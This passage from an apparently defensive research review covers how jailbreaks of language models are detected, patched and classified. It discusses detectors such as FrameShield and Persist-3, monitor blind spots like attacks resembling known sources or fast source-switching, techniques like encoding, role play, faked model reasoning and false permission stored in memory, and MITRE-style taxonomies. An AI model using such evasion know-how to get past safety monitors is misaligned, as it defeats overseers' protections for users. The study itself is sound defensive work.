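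Specialised detectors had a higher median detection rate than general models on only one of the four jailbreak datasets, the forum prompts collected by Shen and colleagues (91.8% against about 73%). An audit by Piet and colleagues found that many of the prompts in that collection are exploits with no payload. A judge that looks for harmful requests could reasonably let those prompts through, but the benchmark counts that as a miss.

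The general models' median response time on jailbreaks was 37 times that of the specialised detectors. GPT-5.2, which detected 90.5% of attacks on average across the four datasets, took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about a dollar per thousand prompts. Newer or larger models within a family mostly raised fewer false alarms, but did not reliably detect more attacks. The benchmark leaves out multi-turn conversations and attacks tailored to a particular model, both of which might be harder for a judge.

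### Does a list of techniques help a judge?

The judges in BELLS-O worked without a taxonomy. When Giarrusso and colleagues added their taxonomy to GPT-5's instructions, GPT-5 detected 78% of the students' jailbreak attempts, up from 66%.

This test left out the tasks about breaking or revealing the system prompt, and GPT-5 read only the user's messages. It recognised 58 attempts both with and without the taxonomy, 13 only with it, and 2 only without it. It missed 18 both times. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would happen less than 1% of the time.

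When naming the techniques, GPT-5 read both sides of the conversation except the model's final reply. With the taxonomy, the average share of the human annotators' labels that GPT-5 found rose by only a few percentage points.

| Level of the taxonomy | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 22% | 26% |
| Techniques | 14% | 20% |
| Variants of techniques | 17% | 23% |

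Better recognition of particular techniques may therefore not be the main reason GPT-5 detected more attempts. A long list of tricks could have made it more likely to flag any prompt. Only a test on harmless role plays and research questions would show whether it did.

Waibl and colleagues ran a similar test with a taxonomy of harms, using 1,400 plain requests, some of them harmless. They added 11 harm categories to a general moderation prompt. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 1.8 for another OpenAI model, stayed the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fell by 2.8 for Mistral Large 3. Both OpenAI models were even more accurate with a short question and no taxonomy. A taxonomy in the prompt can help a judge, but a company would have to test it on the model it plans to use.

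### Separating the request from its framing

The opposite approach is to ignore the harm and look only at how the user presents the request. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to do this without naming any techniques. They divide a prompt into its goal, which corresponds to the payload, and its framing, which includes any exploit. Their detector, FrameShield, flags prompts with unusual framing.

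GPT-4.1 wrote the training prompts, which included sets with the same goal in different framings and sets with the same framing around different goals. A small network then learned to turn a language model's internal activity into two lists of numbers. Prompts with the same goal should have similar numbers in one list, and prompts with the same framing should in the other. FrameShield compares a new prompt's framing numbers with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts, and its threshold is meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

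On prompts from the same benchmark, the version that picks the most informative layer of the model was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads internal activity, was 59% to 75% accurate. However, the method only partly separated framing from goal. On Llama-3-8B, the framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing numbers, and the goal still accounted for 18%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap, because only certain framings make sense for a given goal.

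If the separation worked well, FrameShield could catch a familiar exploit with a new payload, which is the reverse of what a harm-based classifier offers. It would also flag some unusual but harmless role plays, so its 5% target would be too high for a large service that blocked every flagged prompt. The harmful prompts in the benchmark all came from examples produced by PAIR, which writes fluent rewrites, so the results don't show whether FrameShield would detect a very different framing, such as an altered version of the model's own reasoning.

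## Recognising an attack that fits no known category

A detector that looks for harm can block an attack without showing that the technique is new. But when a new technique gets past the detector, someone has to notice it before anyone can add it to a taxonomy or train against it.

Whether an attack counts as new depends on what the defender has on file. Hawkins and colleagues call a jailbreak novel if the detector's training data had no jailbreaks of its type, so the same prompt can be new to one company but not to another. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, by Qian, Cui and colleagues (October 2026), applies this idea to streams of attacks. A source is one attack method used against one model, such as PAIR against Llama-2. A stream is new if it doesn't match any source on file.

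PAIR and TAP are separate sources of attacks, but both could generate the same kind of role play, so an alarm triggered by a new source doesn't show that the taxonomy lacks a category.

How unusual a request looks also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. If a service gets its first customers who write in classical Chinese, their questions about train times will look unlike any earlier requests but be harmless. A plainly worded request for help with gambling can look ordinary and still break a rule that the detector's training data didn't cover.

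### Judging prompts one at a time

The simplest way to look for new attacks is to flag individual prompts that are far from the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small GPT-2 classifier. It measures how far the classifier's internal representation of a prompt is from the average for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones. If both distances are large, it treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and updates itself. In the paper's tests, it flagged 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. It then needed a median of two small training updates to reach its best performance on a new attack, though the slowest case took 38.

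These results may be optimistic, because the researchers trained the classifier on some jailbreaks marked as unfamiliar. When Ming and colleagues ran the same system on Sangfor's six new threats, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts for four of them and none for the other two, which were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language.

*OpenEvoShield* (2026), a defence for groups of cooperating AI agents, has a similar weakness. On average, it flagged 61.8% of attacks from four new categories. It did worst, at 52.2%, on attacks carried over from a different kind of task, because they overlapped in meaning with the agents' normal reasoning.

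### Judging a whole stream

One strange prompt could be an accident, but ten in a row that resemble no known source are harder to dismiss. The main detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, called Persist-3, looks for such runs without using the model's answers:

1. It takes the numbers that the target model computes for a prompt and compresses them to at most 32.
2. It measures the prompt's distance from the centre of each known source, allowing for how widely that source's prompts spread in each direction.
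3. It turns each distance into a p-value, which is roughly the share of that source's stored prompts that are at least as far from the centre.
4. It takes −log p as the evidence against that source and averages it over the last ten prompts.
5. It keeps the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
6. It raises an alarm if the smallest average reaches a threshold three prompts in a row.

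With n stored prompts from a source, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far from the centre) / (n + 1).

If a known source produced the stream, its p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and −log p should average about 1. In that ideal case, the average over ten prompts would reach 2.5 in only about one in 4,500 windows. The researchers used similar thresholds, 2.386 and 2.556, in their main tests.

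Here is an invented example with two known sources, A and B, and a threshold of 2.5.

| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 for A, 0.01 for B | 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| p = 0.05 for A, 0.01 for B | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Five typical of A, then five typical of B | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

In the first row, the prompts look nothing like B's but ordinary for A, so the detector raises no alarm. If the rule required evidence against only one source, it would raise an alarm on nearly every stream, since attacks from A usually look unusual for B. In the second row, the prompts fit neither source, and the detector raises an alarm if the value stays above 2.5 for three prompts.

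The third row shows why a single crossing isn't enough. The attacker has switched from A to B, so neither source explains the whole window, although both are on file. After one more prompt from B, the evidence against B falls to 2.26, so there is no alarm.

Requiring three crossings also let the researchers lower the threshold within the same false-alarm limits. On short streams, Persist-3 detected 46.7% of new sources, compared with 20.7% for a version requiring only one crossing.

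### How many new sources it found

The researchers used eleven attack methods and four models with seven to nine billion parameters, and left one method at a time out of the detector's files. In the main test, each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the new method halfway through. They compared Persist-3 with a cumulative detector, which adds up evidence over the whole stream.

| | Persist-3 | Cumulative detector |
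|---|---|---|
| New sources detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| 95% interval | 33.5% to 62.7% | 49.0% to 79.3% |
| False alarms on streams from one known source | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |
| False alarms on streams that switched between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A false alarm here means that the detector mistook familiar attacks for new ones. The streams contained no harmless traffic, so these figures can't be compared with the false-positive rates of ordinary detectors. The number of false alarms also wasn't always zero. When the researchers divided the same prompts differently and used shorter streams, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms on 2,425 streams and detected 41.4% of new sources.

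The cumulative detector found more new sources because weak evidence can build up over hundreds of prompts, but chance evidence can also build up and cause false alarms. In a separate test with fixed thresholds, its false-alarm rate rose from zero on streams of 40 prompts to 14.8% on streams of 1,000, compared with 1.0% for Persist-3. A company that ran it continuously would have to set the threshold for very long streams or restart the count periodically.

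### New attacks that resemble old ones

Persist-3 detected some methods much more easily than others. For each new method, Qian and colleagues calculated how far the average evidence against the nearest known source exceeded the threshold. Across the eleven methods, this margin correlated with the detection rate at 0.98.

The correlation is so high partly because the similarity measure and the detector's alarms use the same evidence. Predicting the detection rates from a separate measure of similarity would be more impressive. Still, the correlation illustrates a limit of the method. A new attack that closely resembles one of eleven known sources will probably pass as that source, even if it looks nothing like the other ten. If the attack and the source produce exactly the same pattern of p-values, no detector that relies on those p-values can separate them, however many prompts it reads.

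This could do harm because existing detectors don't always catch attacks that resemble known ones. On Llama-3, MTK caught nearly all instances of one suffix-based attack and almost none of another. If the two also look alike to a monitor such as Persist-3, a company that has recorded only the first could miss the second entirely.

### What an alarm is worth

The researchers also replayed stored attacks on Llama-2 to see whether alarms would help an existing detector. After an alarm, every later prompt in the stream went to a stricter review, and they assumed this review would prevent any harmful answer. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each combination intercepted.

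| Existing detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

Adding a monitor raised the share of successful attacks intercepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share couldn't have fallen, because the monitor only added reviews and left the existing detector unchanged.

The extra reviews were not well targeted. Every 100 extra reviews caught between 5.3 and 7.7 successful attacks that the existing detector had missed. Successful attacks made up 5.9% of all prompts in these streams, so reviewing extra prompts at random might have worked about as well. The monitor may be more useful for directing analysts to a new attack than for blocking it.

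### Mixed traffic

The method assumes that someone has already separated the attacks from ordinary traffic. If an existing detector does this, the monitor never receives the attacks that the detector misses, which are the ones a defender most needs to find. If the monitor checks all traffic instead, it will probably raise false alarms constantly, because ordinary requests, such as questions about train times, don't resemble any known attack either.

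The method also assumes that each stretch of the stream comes from one source, but a busy service receives attacks from many people at once. Sorting prompts by account would help only with accounts that send several attacks.

Mixing sources caused both false alarms and misses. Persist-3 raised a false alarm on 61% of streams that switched between known sources every five prompts, compared with 2.7% of those that switched every 40. When a new source alternated with known ones every three prompts, the detector flagged only 8% of the new source's stretches. It flagged 45% when each stretch lasted twelve prompts. Even with the fastest switching, it detected at least one of the new source's stretches in 61% of streams. The researchers didn't test an attacker who could watch the detector and time the switches to avoid it.

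They also didn't test frontier models, whose internal activity might separate new attacks from old ones better or worse.

### From an alarm to a new category

An alarm doesn't identify what triggered it, so someone has to read the prompts and decide whether they contain a new technique, an old technique produced by a new program, or nothing of interest. Qian and colleagues describe how a defender could then add the new source to its files, but they didn't test this step.

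Sangfor has a working process for finding new kinds of harm. Its software measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar training examples, keeps the most distant conversations and groups them by similarity. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, analysts decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

Sangfor relies on people from the start to identify new jailbreak techniques, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of such varied attacks unreliable. Its security staff collect examples from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums, and write a description of each technique. If a technique turned up three times a day, collecting the 30 examples needed for an update would take ten days, far longer than the update.

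A language model then works out rewriting rules from the examples, such as using archaic vocabulary for classical Chinese. It applies the rules to plain requests from ten harm categories and to harmless requests. The system retrains the detector on the examples it has kept from every round. It releases the new version only if F1 reaches 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one.

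Updates for other threats did much less to help the detector recognise the new attack than an update for that attack. Five updates aimed at other threats raised its F1 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols from 58.0% to only 68.7%, while an update aimed at that technique achieved 97%.

The description and examples are also most of what a new taxonomy entry needs, though adding a category to a shared taxonomy may require more evidence. In the meantime, a company can protect itself by retraining, without waiting for others to agree that the category exists.

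*GuardrailAgent* leaves out the human check and chooses public datasets partly by their popularity. This saves analysts' time, but a dataset takes a while to become popular, and an attacker could publish one with false labels.

### Training on a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, made an early case for patching jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to build a detector that stops them all. They took one successful example of each of six techniques and had a language model attempt 1,000 imitations of each. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the examples and imitations, together with harmless prompts.

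On average across three target models, this cut the success rate of the same six techniques by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The models refused only slightly more harmless prompts. The average success rate across original and altered attacks was about 12% without the imitations and 1.3% with all of them.

The altered versions were similar to the originals. In the cipher attacks, for example, the training examples used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The experiment shows that a detector can generalise from one example to similar attacks, at least for the models and attacks of 2024. It doesn't show how to find the first example, because the researchers assumed that the defender had already identified a successful attack.

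Peng and colleagues also explain that a quick patch isn't enough if one answer can cause severe harm, because the damage may be done before anyone responds. Patching works better when attackers need many answers over a long period, or when they try a jailbreak on minor requests first.

### How quickly a company can respond

Anthropic adopted this approach for the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of strengthening the classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a new jailbreak, depending partly on the jailbreak's severity. To find new jailbreaks, the company runs slower, more accurate monitors after the fact, pays people who report jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

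Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, while a flaw that requires a new kind of defence could take weeks to months to fix. The company expects people who want help with biological or chemical weapons to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a ten-day fix could still interrupt them. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from the model.

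Attackers can also look for a new jailbreak once the old one stops working. In a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, only four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. That's a little over a working week, so a skilled attacker might find a new jailbreak about as quickly as the company could block the last one.

These response times are estimates, but a case from June 2026 provides actual dates. The US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the government lifted the controls 19 days later, and the models returned with additional safeguards. The 19 days include the time the government took to decide, so they are a poor measure of how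 long the technical work took.

After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for deciding how serious a jailbreak is when it helps with hacking. The scale combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker can find it

None of these scores depends on whether the technique is new. A familiar role play that worked on many dangerous tasks would rank above a new technique that worked on one. Ranking by severity is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a company that kept only severity scores would have no record of which techniques its detector had missed.

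## What a durable taxonomy would look like

A record of the techniques a detector has missed is useful only if its category names still mean the same thing a year later. Adding categories is therefore not enough for a taxonomy to keep pace in all three senses (placement, prediction and timeliness).

### Requirements

Saying that an attack fits a known category is informative only if the attack could have failed to fit, so each category needs a written test that a prompt can fail. One usable test is whether the prompt gives the model a character to play. Two annotators could apply it to the flight instructor example and agree. Asking whether the prompt manipulates the model would not work as a test, because every jailbreak passes it.

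A prompt should get a label for every test it passes, because a single label leaves out too much when attackers combine techniques. If part of the exploit passes no test, annotators should mark that part "unclassified", and the maintainers should publish how often this happens. PIAtlas can't report this rate, because its class for manipulating instructions includes every injection that fails the other tests.

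Suppose annotators label 400 randomly chosen attacks each quarter, and the number with a part that fits no category rises from 8 (2%) to 32 (8%). That is far more than chance would explain, so someone should read those 32 prompts. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contains only attacks that someone has already noticed. The measured share also depends on how far annotators stretch a category. To check this, two annotators could label some of the prompts independently, and the maintainers could publish how often the two agreed.

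To help defenders predict whether a detector will catch an attack, a category's entry should include measured detection rates as well as a name, and give the detector, model, false-positive rate and date for each rate. Defenders should also be able to look up attack properties separately, because different properties matter to different detectors. For example, the number of turns matters much more to a detector that reads one prompt at a time than to one that reads whole conversations.

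One reason to use separate fields instead of a single tree is that fields need fewer entries and are easier to extend. Suppose a scheme has 4 causes, 50 forms, 5 generation methods, 2 options for the number of turns, 4 input channels and 10 harm categories. Six separate fields would need 75 labels. A tree that branches on all six would need 4 × 50 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 80,000 endpoints, even if each prompt had only one label at each branch. If attackers found a fifth input channel, maintainers would add one label to the fields, compared with 20,000 endpoints to the tree.

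A timely taxonomy has to change without making older results unreadable. Maintainers can manage this with dated versions and a few rules:

- A new technique gets a provisional entry after one confirmed report and a permanent entry once it turns up in independent sources. PIAtlas's requirement of three sources would then delay only the permanent entry.
- Two categories become one if annotators can't reliably tell them apart and a detector trained on either catches the other.
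- When maintainers retire a category, annotators stop applying it to new attacks. The definition and identifier stay on file, because old datasets still use them and the technique may come back.
- Every version comes with a list of which old labels correspond to which new ones, including labels from other schemes.

The rule for merging might have combined the three families of persuasive rewrites in *Beyond AUROC*.

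### Labelling prompts in six fields

The table labels three prompts about how to fold a paper aeroplane. "Paper folding" stands in for a real harm category such as cybercrime. In the first prompt, the flight instructor appears in a novel and the question is in Base64.

Suppose the maintainers wrote the scheme in early 2023, before models that reason at length before answering were in wide use. The second prompt uses the technique behind H-CoT, which they hadn't seen. The user says the aeroplane is for a lesson and adds text that imitates the model's own reasoning. In the third, the user has saved a false claim of permission in the model's long-term memory, as one attacker in the Talos logs did, and asks the question in a later session.

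| Field | Instructor and Base64 | Faked reasoning | Permission saved in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure exploited | Competing objectives, mismatched generalisation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Form | Role play, encoding | Educational pretext, unclassified | Claim of permission |
| Generation method | Handwritten | Handwritten | Handwritten |
| Turns | One | One | Unclassified (spread over two sessions) |
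| Input channel | User's message | User's message | User's message, unclassified |
| Harm category | Paper folding | Paper folding | Paper folding |

Most of the fields still work for both unfamiliar prompts, but the gaps are in different places. The faked reasoning takes a new form, so the defender needs examples of the new wording. The form of the stored permission is familiar, but the defender needs a detector that can read the model's memory. A single tree might have put both prompts in an "other" branch without showing that they require different work.

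The field for the failure exploited is the weakest because the causes are still hypotheses. Annotators should fill it in only when an experiment supports the label, and write "unknown" otherwise. Even the two labels in the first column rest on an analogy with attacks that Wei and colleagues studied. The generation method is often unknowable too, since a company that finds a prompt in its traffic usually can't tell whether a program wrote it.

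Existing work already contains parts of this design. Xu and colleagues keep some features in separate columns, but "multi-round" is one of their seven types, so they have to classify a role play that takes several turns by either its form or its length.

King and colleagues go further for attacks on AI agents. They point out that the same malicious action can arrive through a poisoned file, a web page or the user's own prompt. They define their 12 kinds of attack independently of both the route and the harm, and record six groups of routes separately. One of these groups is poisoned memory, so their scheme already includes the third prompt's missing channel.

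### How computer security separates the levels

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers break into and misuse computer systems. MITRE (2026) says that it grounds the catalogue in real-world observations. ATT&CK has three main levels:

- A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting into a network.
- A technique is a way of achieving it, such as phishing.
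- A procedure is a particular use of the technique, such as the email that one group sent to one bank.

For jailbreaks, the tactic could be getting past the safety training, the technique role play, and the procedure the flight-instructor prompt. If someone replaces the instructor with a ship's captain, maintainers can record the new wording as another procedure under role play, without adding a technique. The old procedures remain available as training examples.

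ATT&CK can also help to describe harm, although its tactics aren't harm categories. When Anthropic used it to classify AI misuse, the company recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. These labels describe what attackers did with AI, not how they got a model to help them, so they could subdivide "cybercrime" in the harm field while a jailbreak taxonomy supplied the form.

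Two other security catalogues record types of flaw and individual flaws separately. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists about a thousand types of weakness, such as failing to check input. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product, and it grows by tens of thousands of entries a year. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in 2021, has its own CVE entry, while CWE describes the general mistakes behind it.

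The jailbreak equivalent of a CVE entry would be a particular prompt that works on a particular version of a model. The equivalent of CWE would list the training failures that such prompts exploit, but researchers haven't established those failures well enough to compile the list. ATT&CK is therefore the more useful precedent for now.

### Where security catalogues put jailbreaks

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which adapts ATT&CK's structure to attacks on AI systems. In 2025, ATLAS treated "LLM Jailbreak" as one technique and prompt injection as another. Someone using it could record that an attacker jailbroke a model to steal data, but would need another scheme to record whether the jailbreak used role play or a cipher.

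Other catalogues draw the boundaries differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST AI 100-2. Its March 2025 edition puts jailbreaks among direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the user, and discusses handwritten jailbreaks using the two causes from *Jailbroken*. OWASP, a software security non-profit, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

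A company that counts "prompt injections" by OWASP's definition may therefore count more than one that uses ATLAS, even if both receive the same attacks. Mappings between schemes would at least make the difference visible, but they can be untidy. King and colleagues mapped their 12 kinds of agent attack to two OWASP lists with 25 categories in total. Ten of the 12 matched more than one category, and five matched prompt injection. Together, the 12 covered only 14 of the 25 categories, three of them partially.

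### How these catalogues change

MITRE releases a major version of ATT&CK about every six months. According to MITRE's *Version History*, each major release raises the first part of the version number, and small releases, such as typo and data corrections, raise the second. MITRE also keeps old versions of the website online, so someone reading a report from 2023 can look up what a technique meant then.

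Some changes to a taxonomy alter what a count means. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of its catalogue split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026. Anthropic had mapped its misuse data to version 18 and said so. Otherwise, a reader who knew only version 19 could not tell which 14 tactics the company meant.

An earlier and much larger change came in July 2020, when MITRE (2020) introduced sub-techniques to the main part of ATT&CK, which reduced the number of techniques from 266 to 156 but added 272 sub-techniques. A count of techniques alone would have shown a 41% fall, although the total number of entries rose to 428. MITRE had released most of the new structure as a trial version four months earlier, and it preserved the old structure.

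Retired categories can come back. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October reports that version 20 restored a technique, last included in version 11, for delivering malicious mobile apps. If MITRE had deleted the old entry, analysts would have found it harder to connect new cases with old ones.

Each new version also creates work for people who have mapped their own data to the catalogue. Bergeron (2025), who oversees such mappings at a MITRE research centre, describes one tool that lists the changes between versions in detail and another that helps users update their mappings. A jailbreak taxonomy would need something similar, because few companies will relabel thousands of prompts by hand twice a year.

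ATLAS has changed faster, growing 27% from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in version 5.1.0 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Many of the additions around that time concerned AI agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list new techniques for discovering an agent's configuration and for using its tools to take data out. In the same release, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and noted the old name beside the new one. By mid-2026, ATLAS had switched to dated version numbers, such as 2026.07 for the data file from MITRE (2026).

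ATLAS's addition of 18 techniques in a month shows that maintainers can add entries quickly when a new kind of system comes into use, but it doesn't mean that attackers invented them all in that time. Maintainers can keep speed from lowering the standard of evidence by showing readers how well established each entry is. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes a "Technique Maturity" filter for ATLAS. For jailbreaks, a similar filter could separate techniques that have worked only in experiments from those found in attackers' own logs.

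### Rating severity instead

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed a system that rates jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Ferreira compares the system to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

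Those criteria closely match three of the four in the draft scale that Anthropic published after Claude Fable 5 returned to service. The fourth is how easily an attacker can find the technique. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic called for an industry-wide scale when it announced the model's return on 30 June.

Anthropic's draft turns the four scores into a level from 0 to 4:

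1. Reviewers score the capability gain. If it is zero, they stop, and the jailbreak is level 0.
2. Otherwise, they score the other three criteria and add up all four scores.
3. The total gives a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.
4. Reviewers can raise the provisional level if the scores seem to understate the risk, but they can't lower it.

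The draft separates expertise in hacking from skill with language models, which are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert in hacking. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. A jailbreak can score high on one criterion and low on the other.

A scale like this can outlast a list of techniques because reviewers don't have to recognise the technique, so the criteria would still apply to methods nobody has thought of yet. Reviewers could have rated the first prompt with faked reasoning on the day someone reported it, even if the maintainers of a taxonomy needed months to agree on a category.

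Individual ratings don't last nearly as well, so they need dates as much as categories do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that lets a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been much more serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, but would be level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can also rise. It scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, then the full score once it is public.

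Severity also doesn't help much with training a detector. One level 3 jailbreak might be a cipher and another a long conversation, and a defender would need different training examples for each. The scale could even draw attention away from an early sign of a new technique. A jailbreak that works on only one software vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, although it might work on many more tasks after small changes.

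Even severity ratings sometimes require knowledge of the technique. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a basic capability that would take a long time to patch, or if it becomes worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. To judge either, someone has to work out how the jailbreak functions. The draft is also specific to hacking, so other harms would need different measures of capability gain. A company would do better to add severity as another dated field than to use it instead of technique labels.

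### Objections to a shared scheme

Software has stable parts, which makes its weaknesses easier to classify than a language model's. Log4Shell affected particular versions of one program, so its CVE entry could list them and engineers could check that an update had removed the flaw. But no line of code makes a model vulnerable to role play, and retraining can change thousands of a model's behaviours at once. The same prompt may also work on one attempt and fail on the next.

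This is a good argument against copying CWE, but a much weaker one against copying ATT&CK, which mostly describes attackers' behaviour rather than the flaws in what they attack. An annotator can identify a prompt's form without knowing the model's internals. King and colleagues applied the same principle to agents, defining each kind of attack by the traces it leaves, such as the files a program opens.

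However, labels that don't depend on the model can't capture differences between models. For example, detectors such as MTK caught an attack on one model while missing it on another. The labels may last for years, but someone has to measure detection again for each new model.

A detailed public list could also help attackers. This risk is more serious for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because a clear description in English may be nearly enough to recreate the attack. Publishing a technique can raise its rating on Anthropic's severity scale.

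Much of the information is already public, however. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their 67 techniques from public sources, and the attackers in the Talos logs mostly needed only false claims of permission. A taxonomy also doesn't need to include working prompts. The maintainers could publish names, membership tests and harmless examples, and share the attacks themselves only with people who build or test defences.

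Detection rates are harder to publish safely, since a table of what each company's detector misses would show attackers where to start. Companies could publish rates for older versions or combined figures for several detectors, and keep each detector's current results private. This would protect the detectors but make the public taxonomy less useful for prediction.

Someone also has to pay for the maintenance. Even CVE, which security teams around the world rely on, came within a day of losing its US government funding in April 2025. MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 to support ATT&CK's long-term future. A new jailbreak taxonomy would start without ATT&CK's many users.

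Reports of new attacks may be harder to get than money. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He says that despite FAR.AI's contacts, developers dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee they will act.

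Companies share some information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025 and a progress update from February 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could maintain a taxonomy, but outsiders might not trust an unclassified rate that developers calculated for their own systems. MLCommons took a more open approach with its jailbreak benchmark, inviting outsiders to join working groups and submit new attack techniques.

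Companies could also contribute to a taxonomy without handing over their users' prompts. They could report how many attacks had each label and how many had a part that no label covered, and briefly describe anything new.

The last objection is that broad categories last because they convey little information. Three causes and a "mixed" category could probably accommodate all jailbreaks written in 2030 without helping anyone stop them. The best reply is to measure how much the categories help with prediction.

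The 16 attacks that Chu and colleagues ran against eight combined defences are enough to test how well a taxonomy's categories predict success rates. A researcher can hide each attack's success rate in turn, predict it from the average for the other attacks in its category, and record the error.

| Prediction for each attack | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average of all the other attacks | 8.2 points |
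| Average of the others in its category | 6.4 points |
| Average of the others that also use, or also don't use, human-written jailbreaks | 5.8 points |

The first row shows how well a single category containing every attack would predict. Such a category would never need updating, but the five production-based categories predict better, and one yes-or-no feature predicts better still. Sixteen attacks are too few to settle which scheme is best, and the yes-or-no feature stood out only after the results were known. A fair comparison would fix the schemes in advance and score them on attacks that appear later.
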